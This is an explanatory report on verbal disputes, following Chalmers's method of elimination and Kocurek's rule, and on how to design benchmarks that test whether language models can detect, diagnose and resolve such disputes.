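# Testing whether language models can detect and resolve verbal disputes

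## What a verbal dispute is and how the elimination test works

A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement about some matter that arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Such disputes occur in science, law and everyday life, and philosophers have at some point described almost every debate in their own subject as verbal. Researchers can test whether a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can recognise and resolve a verbal dispute. To know which answers are correct, they need an account of what makes a dispute verbal. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a detailed account in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), which starts with a quarrel about a squirrel.

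In *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher and psychologist William James describes returning from a walk on a camping trip to find his companions arguing fiercely about an imagined squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man on the other side runs round the tree to see it. It moves round just as fast and keeps the trunk between them, so the man never sees it. He certainly goes round the tree, but the campers were evenly split on whether he goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depended on what they meant by "going round". The man goes round the squirrel if they meant being to the north of it, then east, south, west and north again. He does not if they meant being in front of it, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. James told them that once they made this distinction, they had no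 reason to keep arguing.

Everyone in the camp agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. They disagreed only about whether the phrase "go round" fitted those movements, and once James had separated its two uses, there was nothing left to argue about. Most of the party accepted this. One or two of the "hotter disputants" objected, with more justification than James allowed, that it was a "shuffling evasion" and that they meant plain English "round".

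James thought we should ask of any dispute what practical difference it would make if one side were right, and that the dispute is idle if it would make none. This test does not reliably detect verbal disputes. Chalmers points out that two people could argue over whether the number of odd digits in the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is odd or even. The answer has no practical consequences, but the dispute isn't verbal, because they mean the same thing by every word. Some verbal disputes also have large practical consequences, as when a court has to decide what counts as murder.

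### Chalmers's definition and the narrower one

Chalmers defines a dispute over a sentence S as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S, and their dispute over S arises wholly from that disagreement. In William James's squirrel example, S is "The man goes round the squirrel" and T is "go round".

"In virtue of" means that the disagreement about meaning explains the dispute over S in a stronger sense than merely causing it. If two people argue over the meaning of a word, come to dislike each other and then contradict each other about everything, their later disputes are not verbal. The parties don't have to be able to say what they mean by the word, because their beliefs about it may be tacit and there may be no neat definition to give. The meaning of a word is also more than the list of things it applies to. Two people who disagree about whether a certain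 man is a murderer would list different murderers but may still mean the same thing by "murderer".

A dispute is commonly called verbal if S is equivalent by definition to one sentence for one party and to another for the other, and the parties agree on whether each of those two sentences is true. Chalmers accepts that such a dispute is verbal, at least as long as the agreement is not itself an illusion produced by words, but many verbal disputes do not fit this pattern. In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael declares that the whale is a fish, against Linnaeus, the naturalist who classed it apart from fish. Ishmael knows that whales have lungs and warm blood. He uses "fish" for creatures that look and live like fish, and Linnaeus uses it for a biological kind, but it is doubtful that either could offer a definition. A test that required two clean definitions would miss this dispute.

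A second common proposal is narrower than Chalmers's own. It says that a dispute over S is verbal if and only if S expresses different propositions (roughly, different claims about the world) when each party uses it, and the parties agree that the proposition one of them asserts is true and the proposition the other denies is false. This seems to fit the camp dispute, but Chalmers uses a variant of the story to show that it leaves something out. Suppose that both campers defer to other English speakers, intending "go round" to mean whatever it means in the wider community, and that the community has just one relevant meaning for it. Then both campers use the phrase with the same meaning, although at least one of them is mistaken about what it is. One asserts the proposition that the other denies, and one of them is simply wrong, so their dispute is not verbal on the narrow definition.

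Yet this version is just as pointless as the original. The campers still agree on how the man and the squirrel move, and finding out how English speakers use "go round" would still end the argument. Chalmers therefore calls the dispute broadly verbal though not narrowly verbal, and he uses "verbal dispute" in the broad sense. By insisting on plain English, the hotter disputants were in effect deferring to the community's usage. On that understanding, James was wrong to tell them that both sides were right, though he was still correct that the question was about a word.

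Like deference, insufficient reflection can make a case fit one notion but not the other. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false while believing it to be true. One says that she lied because he mistakenly thinks that any false statement is a lie, though a little thought would lead him to take it back. Both may have the same concept of lying all along, and they still agree on the facts about Sue. If somebody objects that such cases are really disputes about what lying is and do not deserve the label "verbal", Chalmers is willing to call them "schmerbal" instead, as he says in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a revised version of the paper.

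A more serious objection is that the campers' disagreement about "go round" may not explain their disagreement about the squirrel. They may disagree about "go round" because they classify cases like the squirrel differently, or neither disagreement may explain the other. Chalmers does not claim to know that this is wrong. He falls back on a rougher mark of a verbal dispute, which is that the parties would agree about S if they came to agree on the meaning of the key term. In his lecture slides, he gives the example that people who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree on whether Pluto is a planet, whereas people who agree on the meaning of "killed" may disagree forever about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. This mark has exceptions, since two people might feel so friendly after settling a definition that one gives way on a matter of fact. Chalmers treats the definition as a pointer to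 a familiar phenomenon and expects some of its boundaries to stay imprecise. Other philosophers draw the boundaries elsewhere, which affects which diagnoses experts will accept as correct.

### Wholly, partly and merely verbal

The definition covers disputes that are wholly verbal. Many real disputes are partly verbal, arising from a difference over meaning as well as a difference over facts or values. Suppose Anna says the local buses are reliable and Ben says they are not. Anna calls a service reliable if it seldom cancels buses, while Ben also requires the buses to be punctual. They agree that the buses run late, but Anna thinks cancellations are rare and Ben thinks they are common. If Ben adopts Anna's use of the word, they still disagree about cancellations. If the company's figures show that Anna is right about cancellations, they still disagree about what "reliable" means. Dismissing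 the dispute as "just semantics" would therefore overlook half of it, as would only checking the figures.

A wholly verbal dispute is merely verbal only if nothing important depends on how people use the word, as in the camp. In a courtroom, a great deal may depend on whether an act counts as "murder", and the same is true of what a contract promises or what a state recognises as "marriage". Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" carry so much condemnation that a community's decision to apply them changes how people regard the act, even after a philosopher has distinguished the senses. Disputes over such words can be wholly verbal without being merely verbal, though Chalmers notes that some people say "merely verbal" when they mean only "wholly verbal". The distinction matters for grading a model's diagnosis, because a model can be right that two people use a word differently and wrong that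 the dispute therefore doesn't matter.

In verbal agreement, two parties accept the same sentence but understand it differently, so they seem to agree when they do not. This is harder to notice than a dispute because nobody is arguing. Verbal agreement is only one source of false agreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), a study of hidden disagreement in collaborative dialogue, reports that differences of definition made up 18.1% of the 116 hidden disagreements that participants in real meetings confirmed. Most of the others concerned matters such as scope, criteria or procedure.

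All of these labels apply to a dispute between particular parties, not to a sentence taken alone. People who agree on how everything moved can have a verbal dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel." But if two people agree that the man circled some small animal and disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence is factual.

A less artificial example is the debate over whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen, who took opposite sides, may disagree in substance, because they also disagree about whether people could be morally responsible in a deterministic world. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom also take opposite sides on free will, but they may largely agree about responsibility, in which case their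 dispute may be mostly about the words "free will". So whether the free will debate is verbal depends on who is debating. Likewise, a model can't tell whether a dispute over "Pluto is a planet" is verbal from that sentence alone, so a test needs to include what each party already accepts.

### The method of elimination

James resolved his dispute by distinguishing senses. That works when somebody can say what the senses are, which may be difficult for words like "fish". One can also try to find out what a word means in the wider community, but that may take a lot of empirical research. Chalmers wanted a procedure that does not depend on analysing meanings, and he calls it the method of elimination. It applies to a dispute over a sentence S that might be verbal with respect to a word T, and it has three steps.

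1. Bar the parties from using T.
2. Look for a sentence S′, in the vocabulary that remains, over which the parties still disagree non-verbally. The disagreement over S′ has to be part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute is not wholly verbal, or at the least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute is wholly verbal, with one kind of exception.

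Put informally, one asks the parties to say what they disagree about without using or mentioning the word.

Two people might disagree over whether O. J. Simpson, the American football star whom a jury acquitted in 1995 of killing his former wife and her friend, is a murderer. They can continue to disagree without using the word "murderer", because one believes that Simpson slashed his former wife's neck with a knife and the other does not. That disagreement is plainly part of what they were arguing about, so the original dispute was not wholly verbal. Two people who know the same astronomy might also disagree over whether Pluto is a planet. They agree on Pluto's size, orbit and neighbours. Without the word "planet", it is hard to find anything else about Pluto for them to disagree over, and if there is nothing, the dispute was verbal.

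Chalmers's revised version replaces the Simpson example with the question of whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. Without the word "alone", the parties can still disagree about whether others helped Oswald in his plan to kill Kennedy. Chalmers also says in the revision that the remaining dispute should involve more basic expressions than the original dispute. This guards against passing the test by replacing one contested word with another that is no clearer.

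One clear example of a sentence S′ is enough to show that a dispute is at least partly substantive, but failing to find one supports the verdict "wholly verbal" only to the extent that the search was thorough. A hurried or unimaginative searcher, human or machine, will therefore judge too many disputes to be verbal.

### When one dispute is part of another

Step two depends on the phrase "part of", and without some limit on it one could always find some disagreement or other between two people. S′ need not be a paraphrase of S. "Simpson slashed his former wife's neck" does not mean "Simpson is a murderer", and it has only to capture some aspect of what is at issue. Chalmers would most naturally say that the parties disagree over S partly in virtue of disagreeing over S′. Because that relation is contentious, he also offers a counterfactual test that is easier to apply. The dispute over S′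 is part of the dispute over S if two conditions hold:

- if both parties came to accept S′, then as reasonable people they would both accept S;
- if both came to reject S′, then as reasonable people they would both reject S.

This is too broad. Suppose the two people arguing about Pluto also disagree about whether astronomical terms should follow whatever usage is most helpful to science. Settling that might well settle whether they call Pluto a planet, but only by settling how to use the word "planet", so it gives no reason to think they ever disagreed about Pluto. Chalmers calls such a link metalinguistically mediated and excludes it by stipulation. He still counts questions about how people ought to use a word as substantive, and he thinks the public argument among astronomers is best understood as being about how to use "planet". But the parties do better to discuss such questions as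 questions about a word.

Some false positives remain even with the stipulation. In an example of Chalmers's, S means p to Jo and q to Mo. Both accept p and reject q, so Jo asserts S, Mo denies it, and their dispute is verbal. Jo also accepts a further claim r, which Mo rejects, and both treat r as evidence. If Mo came to accept r, he would accept q as well, and both would then assert S. If Jo gave up r, he would give up p, and both would deny S. The disagreement over r therefore meets both conditions, even though the dispute over S was wholly verbal. Chalmers expects such cases to be uncommon and is not very concerned about them, because the method has still led Jo and Mo to a real disagreement. An examiner should be somewhat more concerned, because a model that found r might wrongly report that the original dispute was not verbal.

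The test can also be too strict. Anna and Ben disagree about how often the bus company cancels buses, and this is part of their quarrel over "reliable". But if they came to agree that cancellations are rare, Ben would still deny that the buses are reliable, because they run late, so the first condition fails. The looser wording in Chalmers's slides suits partly verbal disputes better, because it requires only that settling S′ would go some way towards settling S.

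### Repeating the test, and splitting a word in two

Barring one word often exposes another with the same problem. If two people stop saying "free will" and find that they disagree about whether determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, this is some evidence that their dispute is substantive. But they may understand "moral responsibility" differently, so the test should be repeated with that phrase barred too. Barring all the undisputed synonyms and cognates of a word at the outset saves time, since otherwise the parties will just continue the same argument using "freedom of the will". This can fail if the parties disagree about which words are synonyms.

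Chalmers calls his version of the test for questions of the form "What is X?" the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. We then bar the word "freedom" and replace it with two new ones, "freedom<sub>1</sub>" for the first ability and "freedom<sub>2</sub>" for the second, and check whether the two people still disagree about anything they can state with these words. One may hold that moral responsibility requires freedom<sub>2</sub> and the other that it does not, which gives them a clearer question than the one they began with. But their argument over what freedom is was verbal if they agree about everything they can state with the new words, such as that freedom<sub>1</sub> is somewhat valuable and brings a diluted kind of responsibility, and that freedom<sub>2</sub>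 would be more valuable still.

After this exercise, people sometimes reply that they still disagree about which of the two really is freedom. James's more heated disputants made the same complaint. Chalmers answers that once everybody agrees about the properties and the value of both kinds, it is hard to see what else could depend on the question, apart from which of them English speakers call "freedom", which is for linguists to settle. He concedes that one could make the question matter, for instance by offering a prize to whoever is right, but a study of usage would then be enough to award the prize. He compares this with a dispute over the exact position of some particle, which is ordinarily pointless. If an asteroid's path towards the earth depended on that position, the dispute would matter, and a study of usage would not help to resolve it.

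Philosophers who think true beliefs are valuable for their own sake may not be persuaded, and Chalmers does not claim to refute every version of their view. He says only that valuing the extra truth, after one knows everything else, would seem fetishistic.

### Where the vocabulary runs out

The exception in step three is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only predicate were "tall", speakers barred from using that word could not state a disagreement about anybody's height, although they may well have one, because the language would have no other predicate to state it with.

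English is much richer, but Chalmers thinks the same thing can happen with a few very basic concepts. A Kantian holds that an act is right if and only if it has a certain property related to duty, and a consequentialist holds that it is right if and only if it has a certain kind of consequence. If we bar "right", they can still disagree about what people ought to do. If we also bar "ought", "good" and every other moral word, they may find that they agree on all the non-moral facts about every action and have no disagreement left to state. Strictly applied, the method counts their dispute as verbal, though to most people it seems substantive. Something similar happens in disputes over whether mice are conscious. If we bar "conscious", the parties end up disputing whether mice have experiences or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, which brings them little closer to a resolution.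 Chalmers calls these bedrock disputes. They are substantive, but they don't rest on any dispute in more basic terms.

Anyone losing an argument about words can claim that the disputed word is bedrock, but Chalmers says this claim is seldom plausible. If two people agree on everything they can say about an object without using "car" and its cognates, but still argue over whether it is a car, nobody would think they had missed a deep fact about cars. He thinks the same is true of "physicalism", but not of "ought" or "conscious".

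The elimination test does not tell these two groups apart, and philosophers disagree about how to divide them. Daniel Dennett argues that once we have settled how a creature discriminates, reports and otherwise functions, further questions about its consciousness are empty. On that view, the dispute over mice is either verbal or becomes a dispute about functions. Other critics might deny that there are any bedrock concepts, and hold that words can clarify one another, so that "see" can be used to explain "conscious" as well as the reverse. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against them. Disputes about morality or consciousness are therefore poor test items for language models when the examiner needs an undisputed answer, but they are useful for testing whether a model knows that running out of words does not prove a dispute verbal.

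Chalmers presents the method as a heuristic. He denies that it defines a verbal dispute or mechanically determines which disputes are verbal. As a definition it would be circular, because step two requires a sentence over which the parties disagree *non-verbally*. Whoever applies the method must already be able to recognise a non-verbal disagreement in a clear case, and the method then helps them extend that judgement to unclear cases. Anyone who uses it to write an answer key for a set of disputes therefore has to exercise the same judgement that the key is supposed to measure.

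### Four skills

The method also assumes that someone already suspects a particular word. In ordinary life nobody identifies the word in advance, and a person or model has to do four things to handle a verbal dispute well. A test can examine each of them separately.

James noticed that his friends might be using their words differently, which they had missed through hours of arguing. In a verbal agreement, where people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it, noticing the difference is most of the task.

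Someone can sense that two people are talking past each other and still blame the wrong expression. In William James's squirrel example, a camper might have started by defining "squirrel", when the campers were using "go round" in different senses.

The elimination test restates each position without the disputed word. In the squirrel dispute, replacing "goes round" with "circles" changes nothing. Leaving out part of what a speaker meant is worse, because it can hide a real disagreement, so each restatement needs to be checked against what the speaker meant.

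**Saying what dispute remains.** There may be no dispute left, or there may be one about facts, values, or how people should use the word. One can go wrong by inventing a remaining dispute, or by over-diagnosis, which means calling a dispute verbal, or merely verbal, when it is not.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. A model could identify "reliable" as the word Anna and Ben use differently, state correctly what each means by it, and then conclude that they do not really disagree, without taking the cancellations into account. A test that gives the model the disputed word and asks for a restatement does not test the first two skills, and a test that asks only for the label "verbal" or "substantive" shows little about how the model chose it.

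Much of the interest in such skills comes from people who hope to use AI in research on questions that experiments cannot settle. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith divides research on making AI systems behave as people intend into work that experiments or formal methods can check and "conceptual" work that they cannot easily check. He is more optimistic about automating the first kind. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he says philosophy may be the hardest case because philosophical claims, unlike forecasts, can never be checked against what happens. Finding out whether two sides disagree at all is one of the few ways to make progress when no experiment will show which side is right.

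Models are improving at this kind of reasoning in general. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of reasoning about questions with little empirical evidence and no practically verifiable answer. They cover judging arguments, keeping stated beliefs consistent, and decision theory, but not diagnosing verbal disputes. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

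Human experts could also use help with verbal disputes. Several researchers independently rated critiques of short philosophical texts for an earlier version of the argument-judging benchmark described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), then met to discuss their differences. Differing interpretations of the texts and critiques were among the most common causes of large disagreements, and a much bigger cause than opposing views on the philosophical questions. In one case, the raters could not agree on what a blog post's conclusion was, even though the post's author was one of them. Their views on how central a critique of the post was depended on how they read that conclusion.

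## Building disputes whose correct diagnosis is known

Diagnosing existing disputes with the elimination test takes the same judgement that the test of the models is meant to measure, so a test designer does better to construct new ones. Before writing any dialogue, the designer decides what each speaker means by the disputed word and what each believes about the facts, and states those beliefs without using the word. The designer can then work out the diagnosis by giving both speakers the same meaning and checking whether they still disagree.

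The philosopher Alexander Kocurek gives a precise rule for this in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*. He represents a speaker as a pair (*B*, *i*), where *B* is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that the speaker's beliefs leave open, and *i* is an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to every word. The speaker accepts a sentence S if S, read according to *i*, is true in every world in *B*, and rejects S if it is false in every one. Suppose one speaker accepts S and another rejects it, and each then judges S by the other's interpretation while keeping their own beliefs.

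- If neither verdict survives, the dispute is wholly verbal.
- If both verdicts survive, it is wholly factual, which is the main kind of substantive dispute.
- If exactly one survives, it is partly verbal.

### The reliability example

The following example was invented for this report. Amir and Beth use the same online service and are discussing the sentence "The service was reliable last month." The month had 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. On the *uptime meaning*, a service is reliable if it runs for at least 99.9% of the month, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in total. On the *ten-minute meaning*, it is reliable if no single outage lasts more than 10 minutes.

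Only Beth changes from case to case. Amir always uses the uptime meaning and believes there was one outage, of 25 minutes. That makes the uptime 1 − 25/43,200, or 99.942%, so he says the service was reliable.

| Type | Beth's meaning | Beth's belief | Beth's verdict | If both use the uptime meaning | If both use the ten-minute meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal dispute | Ten-minute | One 25-minute outage (99.942% uptime) | Not reliable | Both say reliable | Both say not reliable |
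| Substantive dispute | Uptime | One 60-minute outage (99.861%) | Not reliable | They disagree | Neither speaker means this |
| Partly verbal dispute | Ten-minute | One 60-minute outage (99.861%) | Not reliable | They disagree | Both say not reliable |
| Verbal agreement | Ten-minute | Six 9-minute outages (99.875%) | Reliable | They disagree | They disagree |

In the verbal dispute, Amir and Beth agree about everything that happened to the service. In the substantive dispute, they mean the same thing by "reliable" but disagree by 35 minutes about how long the outage lasted.

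The partly verbal dispute combines both differences. If Beth adopts Amir's uptime meaning, she still says that the service was unreliable, because she thinks it was down for an hour. If Amir adopts Beth's ten-minute meaning, he agrees that it was unreliable, because even 25 minutes is too long. If the service's log shows 60 minutes of downtime, Amir will concede on his own meaning and the argument will end. If it shows 25, they will still disagree, but only about what "reliable" means.

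In the verbal agreement, Amir and Beth both say that the service was reliable. But six outages of nine minutes add up to 54 minutes, so each would call the service unreliable in the other's sense of the word. They agree only because they mean different things by "reliable", and their agreement hides a disagreement about how often the service failed and for how long.

For every dispute, a designer has to work out what each speaker would say under each meaning, because knowing that their meanings and beliefs differ isn't enough to tell whether the dispute is verbal or factual. Suppose Beth uses the ten-minute meaning and thinks the outage lasted 30 minutes, while Amir still thinks it lasted 25. Their meanings and beliefs both differ, but the dispute is wholly verbal, because both would say "reliable" on the uptime meaning and "not reliable" on the ten-minute one. Suppose instead that Amir thinks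 the outage lasted five minutes and Beth thinks it lasted 60. They would disagree whichever meaning they shared, so the dispute is wholly factual even though they define the word differently.

Vague beliefs also cause problems for Kocurek's rule. If Beth uses the ten-minute meaning and thinks only that the outage lasted between 20 and 50 minutes, she neither accepts nor rejects "reliable" on the uptime meaning. The rule then counts her dispute with Amir as wholly verbal, even though only Amir is sure that the uptime exceeded 99.9%. Giving both speakers definite beliefs is simpler.

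The calculation also does not determine whether a wholly verbal dispute is *merely* verbal. To make it more than merely verbal, the designer has to add stakes, such as a contract that promises Amir and Beth a refund for any month in which the service is not "reliable".

### Why a test needs all four

A model that answers "verbal" every time scores 100% on a set made up only of verbal disputes, but 25% on a set with equal numbers of the four types, where the substantive and partly verbal items reveal its over-diagnosis. The items also need to be matched by topic. If the verbal disputes were about planets and the substantive ones about murder trials, a model could learn to answer by topic. Amir and Beth discuss the same service in the same sentence each time, so the topic gives no clue to the answer.

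The four types also help distinguish between some shortcuts a model might plausibly use. A model that checks only for a difference in definitions will label the partly verbal dispute verbal, while one that checks only for a difference in the facts will label it substantive. A model that checks for open contradiction will miss the verbal agreement. Adding a plain agreement, in which Beth shares both Amir's meaning and his belief, helps because otherwise a model could label every agreement verbal without making a mistake.

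The designer should ask for three answers to each item and score them separately: the type of dispute, the word that the speakers use differently (if there is one), and what they still disagree about once that difference is set aside. On the partly verbal item, one model might answer that the dispute is verbal, that the word is "reliable", and that no disagreement remains. Another might answer that the dispute is substantive, that the speakers use no word differently, and that they disagree about how long the outage lasted. Each model gets one of the three answers right, but they make opposite mistakes, which an average score would hide. The share of items on which a model gets all three right is also worth reporting.

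Because the designer knows what each speaker believes, part of the marking can be automatic. A correct statement of the remaining dispute must avoid "reliable" and its synonyms, and it must be true according to one speaker's beliefs and false according to the other's. Settling the dispute must also be able to change at least one speaker's verdict. If Amir blames the outage on a power cut and Beth blames a software update, they disagree about the cause, but settling the cause would not change either verdict. Including an irrelevant disagreement like this tests whether a model can identify what the argument is about, rather than just any difference between the speakers. For wholly verbal items, the designer should decide beforehand whether to accept "how people ought to use 'reliable'" as well as "nothing" as the answer.

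### How planted labels go wrong

The calculation guarantees that the label is correct for Amir and Beth as the designer imagined them, but the model is given only their dialogue, which can reveal too much or too little.

A dispute gives away its diagnosis most obviously when the speakers say what they mean by the disputed term. In Joe Lau and Jonathan Chan's online tutorial on verbal disputes, two teachers argue over who is the best student in the class. One favours the student with the highest average grade, the other favours the student with the most A grades, and both state their reasons. The example is good for teaching, but to diagnose it in a test, a model would need to do little more than notice that the two stated criteria differ.

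Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, measured how often a definition reveals the answer through shared wording alone. They wrote multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a special meaning of some word, then applied a crude rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the definition, without using the question. On 456 questions about an invented vocabulary, this rule picked the keyed answer 68.6% of the time. When they shuffled the definitions among the words, the figure fell to 6.7%.

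A better dialogue shows the meanings through the speakers' verdicts. Amir can say that 25 minutes is nothing over a whole month, and Beth that it is far too long to be cut off. Those remarks fit several meanings, so the speakers should also judge another month, with six outages of nine minutes each. Amir calls that month unreliable and Beth says it was fine. She has now condemned a month with 25 minutes of downtime and approved one with 54, which makes sense only if she cares about the length of each outage. A careful reader can work out a definition that neither speaker has stated. *Illusion of Alignment* takes a related approach to verbal agreement. It plants the differences before generating each dialogue and bars the speakers from debating them openly.

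If a language model writes the dialogues, patterns in its writing can also reveal the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, studied this in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They gave three models the instructions that crowd workers had followed to write the second sentence of each pair. Then they trained a classifier on the second sentences alone, which should contain little information about the label. It identified the label for 72% of the human-written items and for 86% to 96% of the model-written ones.

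Single words were often strong clues to the label. GPT-4 wrote so many contradictions about people swimming in a pool that 92% of its examples containing the word "swimming" were contradictions. The three models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are old, and newer ones will produce other patterns, but the check is easy to repeat. A model writing disputes could easily include phrases such as "it depends what you mean" in the verbal ones and leave them out of the substantive ones.

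The matched set makes this check simple. Amir has the same meaning and belief in all four cases, so his lines can be identical, and a classifier that reads only his side should do no better than chance. Beth's lines vary, but the designer can pair each version of her with different partners so that her lines alone don't reveal the label. For example, if Beth uses the ten-minute meaning and believes the outage lasted 25 minutes, her dispute with the usual Amir is verbal, but her dispute with an Amir who shares her meaning and thinks the outage lasted five minutes is substantive. Using the same model to write and judge the items also risks bias, so *Illusion of Alignment* had a different company's model and two trained annotators re-score its test set.

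Famous cases such as William James's squirrel and Pluto bring a different problem, because any large model's training data probably includes them many times, together with the diagnosis. The model may repeat the diagnosis without working anything out. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) showed how strongly memorized text can affect a model's answers. Its Memo Trap task asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", which normally ends in "fonder". In most series of models, accuracy on this task fell steadily as the models got larger, and GPT-4 scored below chance.

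A designer can test for memorization by altering a famous case so that the correct diagnosis changes. For example, both campers could take "goes round" to mean passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, while one of them believes that the man turned back halfway. They would still disagree about the sentence "The man goes round the squirrel", but the dispute would now be substantive. A model that gets the original right and the altered version wrong probably remembered the original answer.

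Speakers who defer to common usage make the correct label uncertain. Suppose Amir and Beth both mean by "reliable" whatever their contract means by it. Amir thinks the contract requires 99.9% uptime, Beth thinks it forbids outages of more than ten minutes, and both know about the single 25-minute outage. Kocurek offers two ways to extend the rule to such speakers. The first aligns what each of them takes the word to mean. This removes the dispute, so it counts as wholly verbal. The second aligns their plans for using the word. They already have the same plan, so the dispute remains and counts as wholly factual, with at least one of them having misread the contract. Kocurek sees no need to choose between the two versions, and relates them loosely to Chalmers's broad and narrow notions of a verbal dispute. Anyone writing an answer key, however, has to choose one version or accept both answers.

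Kocurek notes that speakers often defer, meaning that they intend to use words as their community does, so a dialogue that doesn't mention deference will usually suggest it. Speakers may also differ over deference without realising it. *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement* (De Brabanter and Leclercq, 2023) classifies verbal disputes between people who differ, consciously or not, about what fixes a word's meaning. A speaker can rule deference out, like the man in one of Kocurek's dialogues who hears the astronomers' definition and replies, "I don't care about that. Pluto is still a planet to me." But such a line hints that the dispute is verbal, so the designer should put an equivalent line in every item or in none.

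### Whether models keep to a stipulated meaning

To diagnose Amir and Beth's dispute, a model has to apply a meaning that may not be its own default. A few years ago, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of the 11 winners, Redefine, consists of 1,244 items that give a familiar word or symbol a new meaning. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and the model chooses between 4 and 3. The human checkers agreed with the answer key on every item they sampled. In every series of models tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the series it scored at or below chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models relied more on what they had learned in training and less on the prompt.

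*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that this trend did not last on six of the contest's 11 tasks, where performance rose again with larger models. Wu and Xiao recently gave the same 1,244 Redefine items to three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When the redefinition was removed, the two GPT models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were clearly responding to it. A designer should therefore check whether each model can follow a redefinition before blaming a wrong diagnosis on poor reasoning about disputes.

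Understanding a dispute also requires setting one speaker's meaning aside when reading the other, and models can keep applying a definition when they shouldn't. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave familiar Mandarin nouns new English meanings, such as "apple" for the word for a programmer, and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them. The models used the new meaning in 75% of their translations. They still used it in 60% when the prompt told them to rely on ordinary Mandarin and ignore any new rule, and seven of the nine did so in most of their translations. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the overall figure to 57%. Apart from GPT-5.5, the models were small or fairly old, and none had to keep track of two speakers. But a model that cannot set a definition aside when told to might read Amir's meaning into Beth's words.

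Later text can also disturb a stipulated meaning. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to interpret one word as another, then measured which word it preferred for filling a gap in a sentence. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction by itself reversed the preference. For example, if told to interpret "letter" as "mouse", the model would tend to fill the gap in "The cat chased a tiny grey ___" with "letter".

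The researchers then inserted one more sentence before the gap. When that sentence was "The mouse eats crumbs", which uses the animal's old name, the model's preference switched back. When it used the redefined word in its old sense, the effect of the instruction weakened but did not reverse. Without the instruction, the inserted sentences made almost no difference. Dialogues contain many sentences like these, because each speaker keeps using the word after the other has explained it. The designer can check whether a model has lost track by asking it at the end what each speaker means by the word.

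### When nobody states the definition

In most real disputes nobody announces a definition, and it is hard to notice that a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning. Wu and Xiao mainly studied this problem. In one of their examples, a distribution agreement uses "Trademarks" only for the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause and correctly when it also saw the definition.

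Their best-controlled questions use vocabulary invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. They fixed the meaning of each word before generating any text, much as a designer of verbal disputes would. Some of the words were common ones with a new meaning, some were made up, and some kept their usual meaning. Without the definitions, the models gave wrong answers at these rates:

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
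|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The model that followed almost every stated redefinition was wrong on more than a third of the questions about redefined common words when nobody stated the new meaning. Invented words caused fewer errors, although they are rarer. Building the test disputes around made-up words would therefore remove much of the difficulty, even though no model can have memorised them. It would also make the disputes less typical, since verbal disputes are generally about the meanings of familiar words.

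Asking the model again did not help much. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly, and on 93 of those it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Its stated confidence was not a useful sign of error either. For redefined common words, Wu and Xiao found that a randomly chosen wrong answer had lower stated confidence than a randomly chosen right one 46% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A consistent and confident diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a model has considered other meanings.

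Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on these questions from 70% to 97%. The overlap in wording described above may explain some of this gain, but accuracy still rose from 62% to 91% on 180 questions where the overlap check found no such clue. When the model wrote its own explanation of the word without seeing the source, its accuracy on the full set rose only to 71%. So a model that defines "reliable" for itself before reading what Amir and Beth say may only be writing down the meaning it assumes by default.

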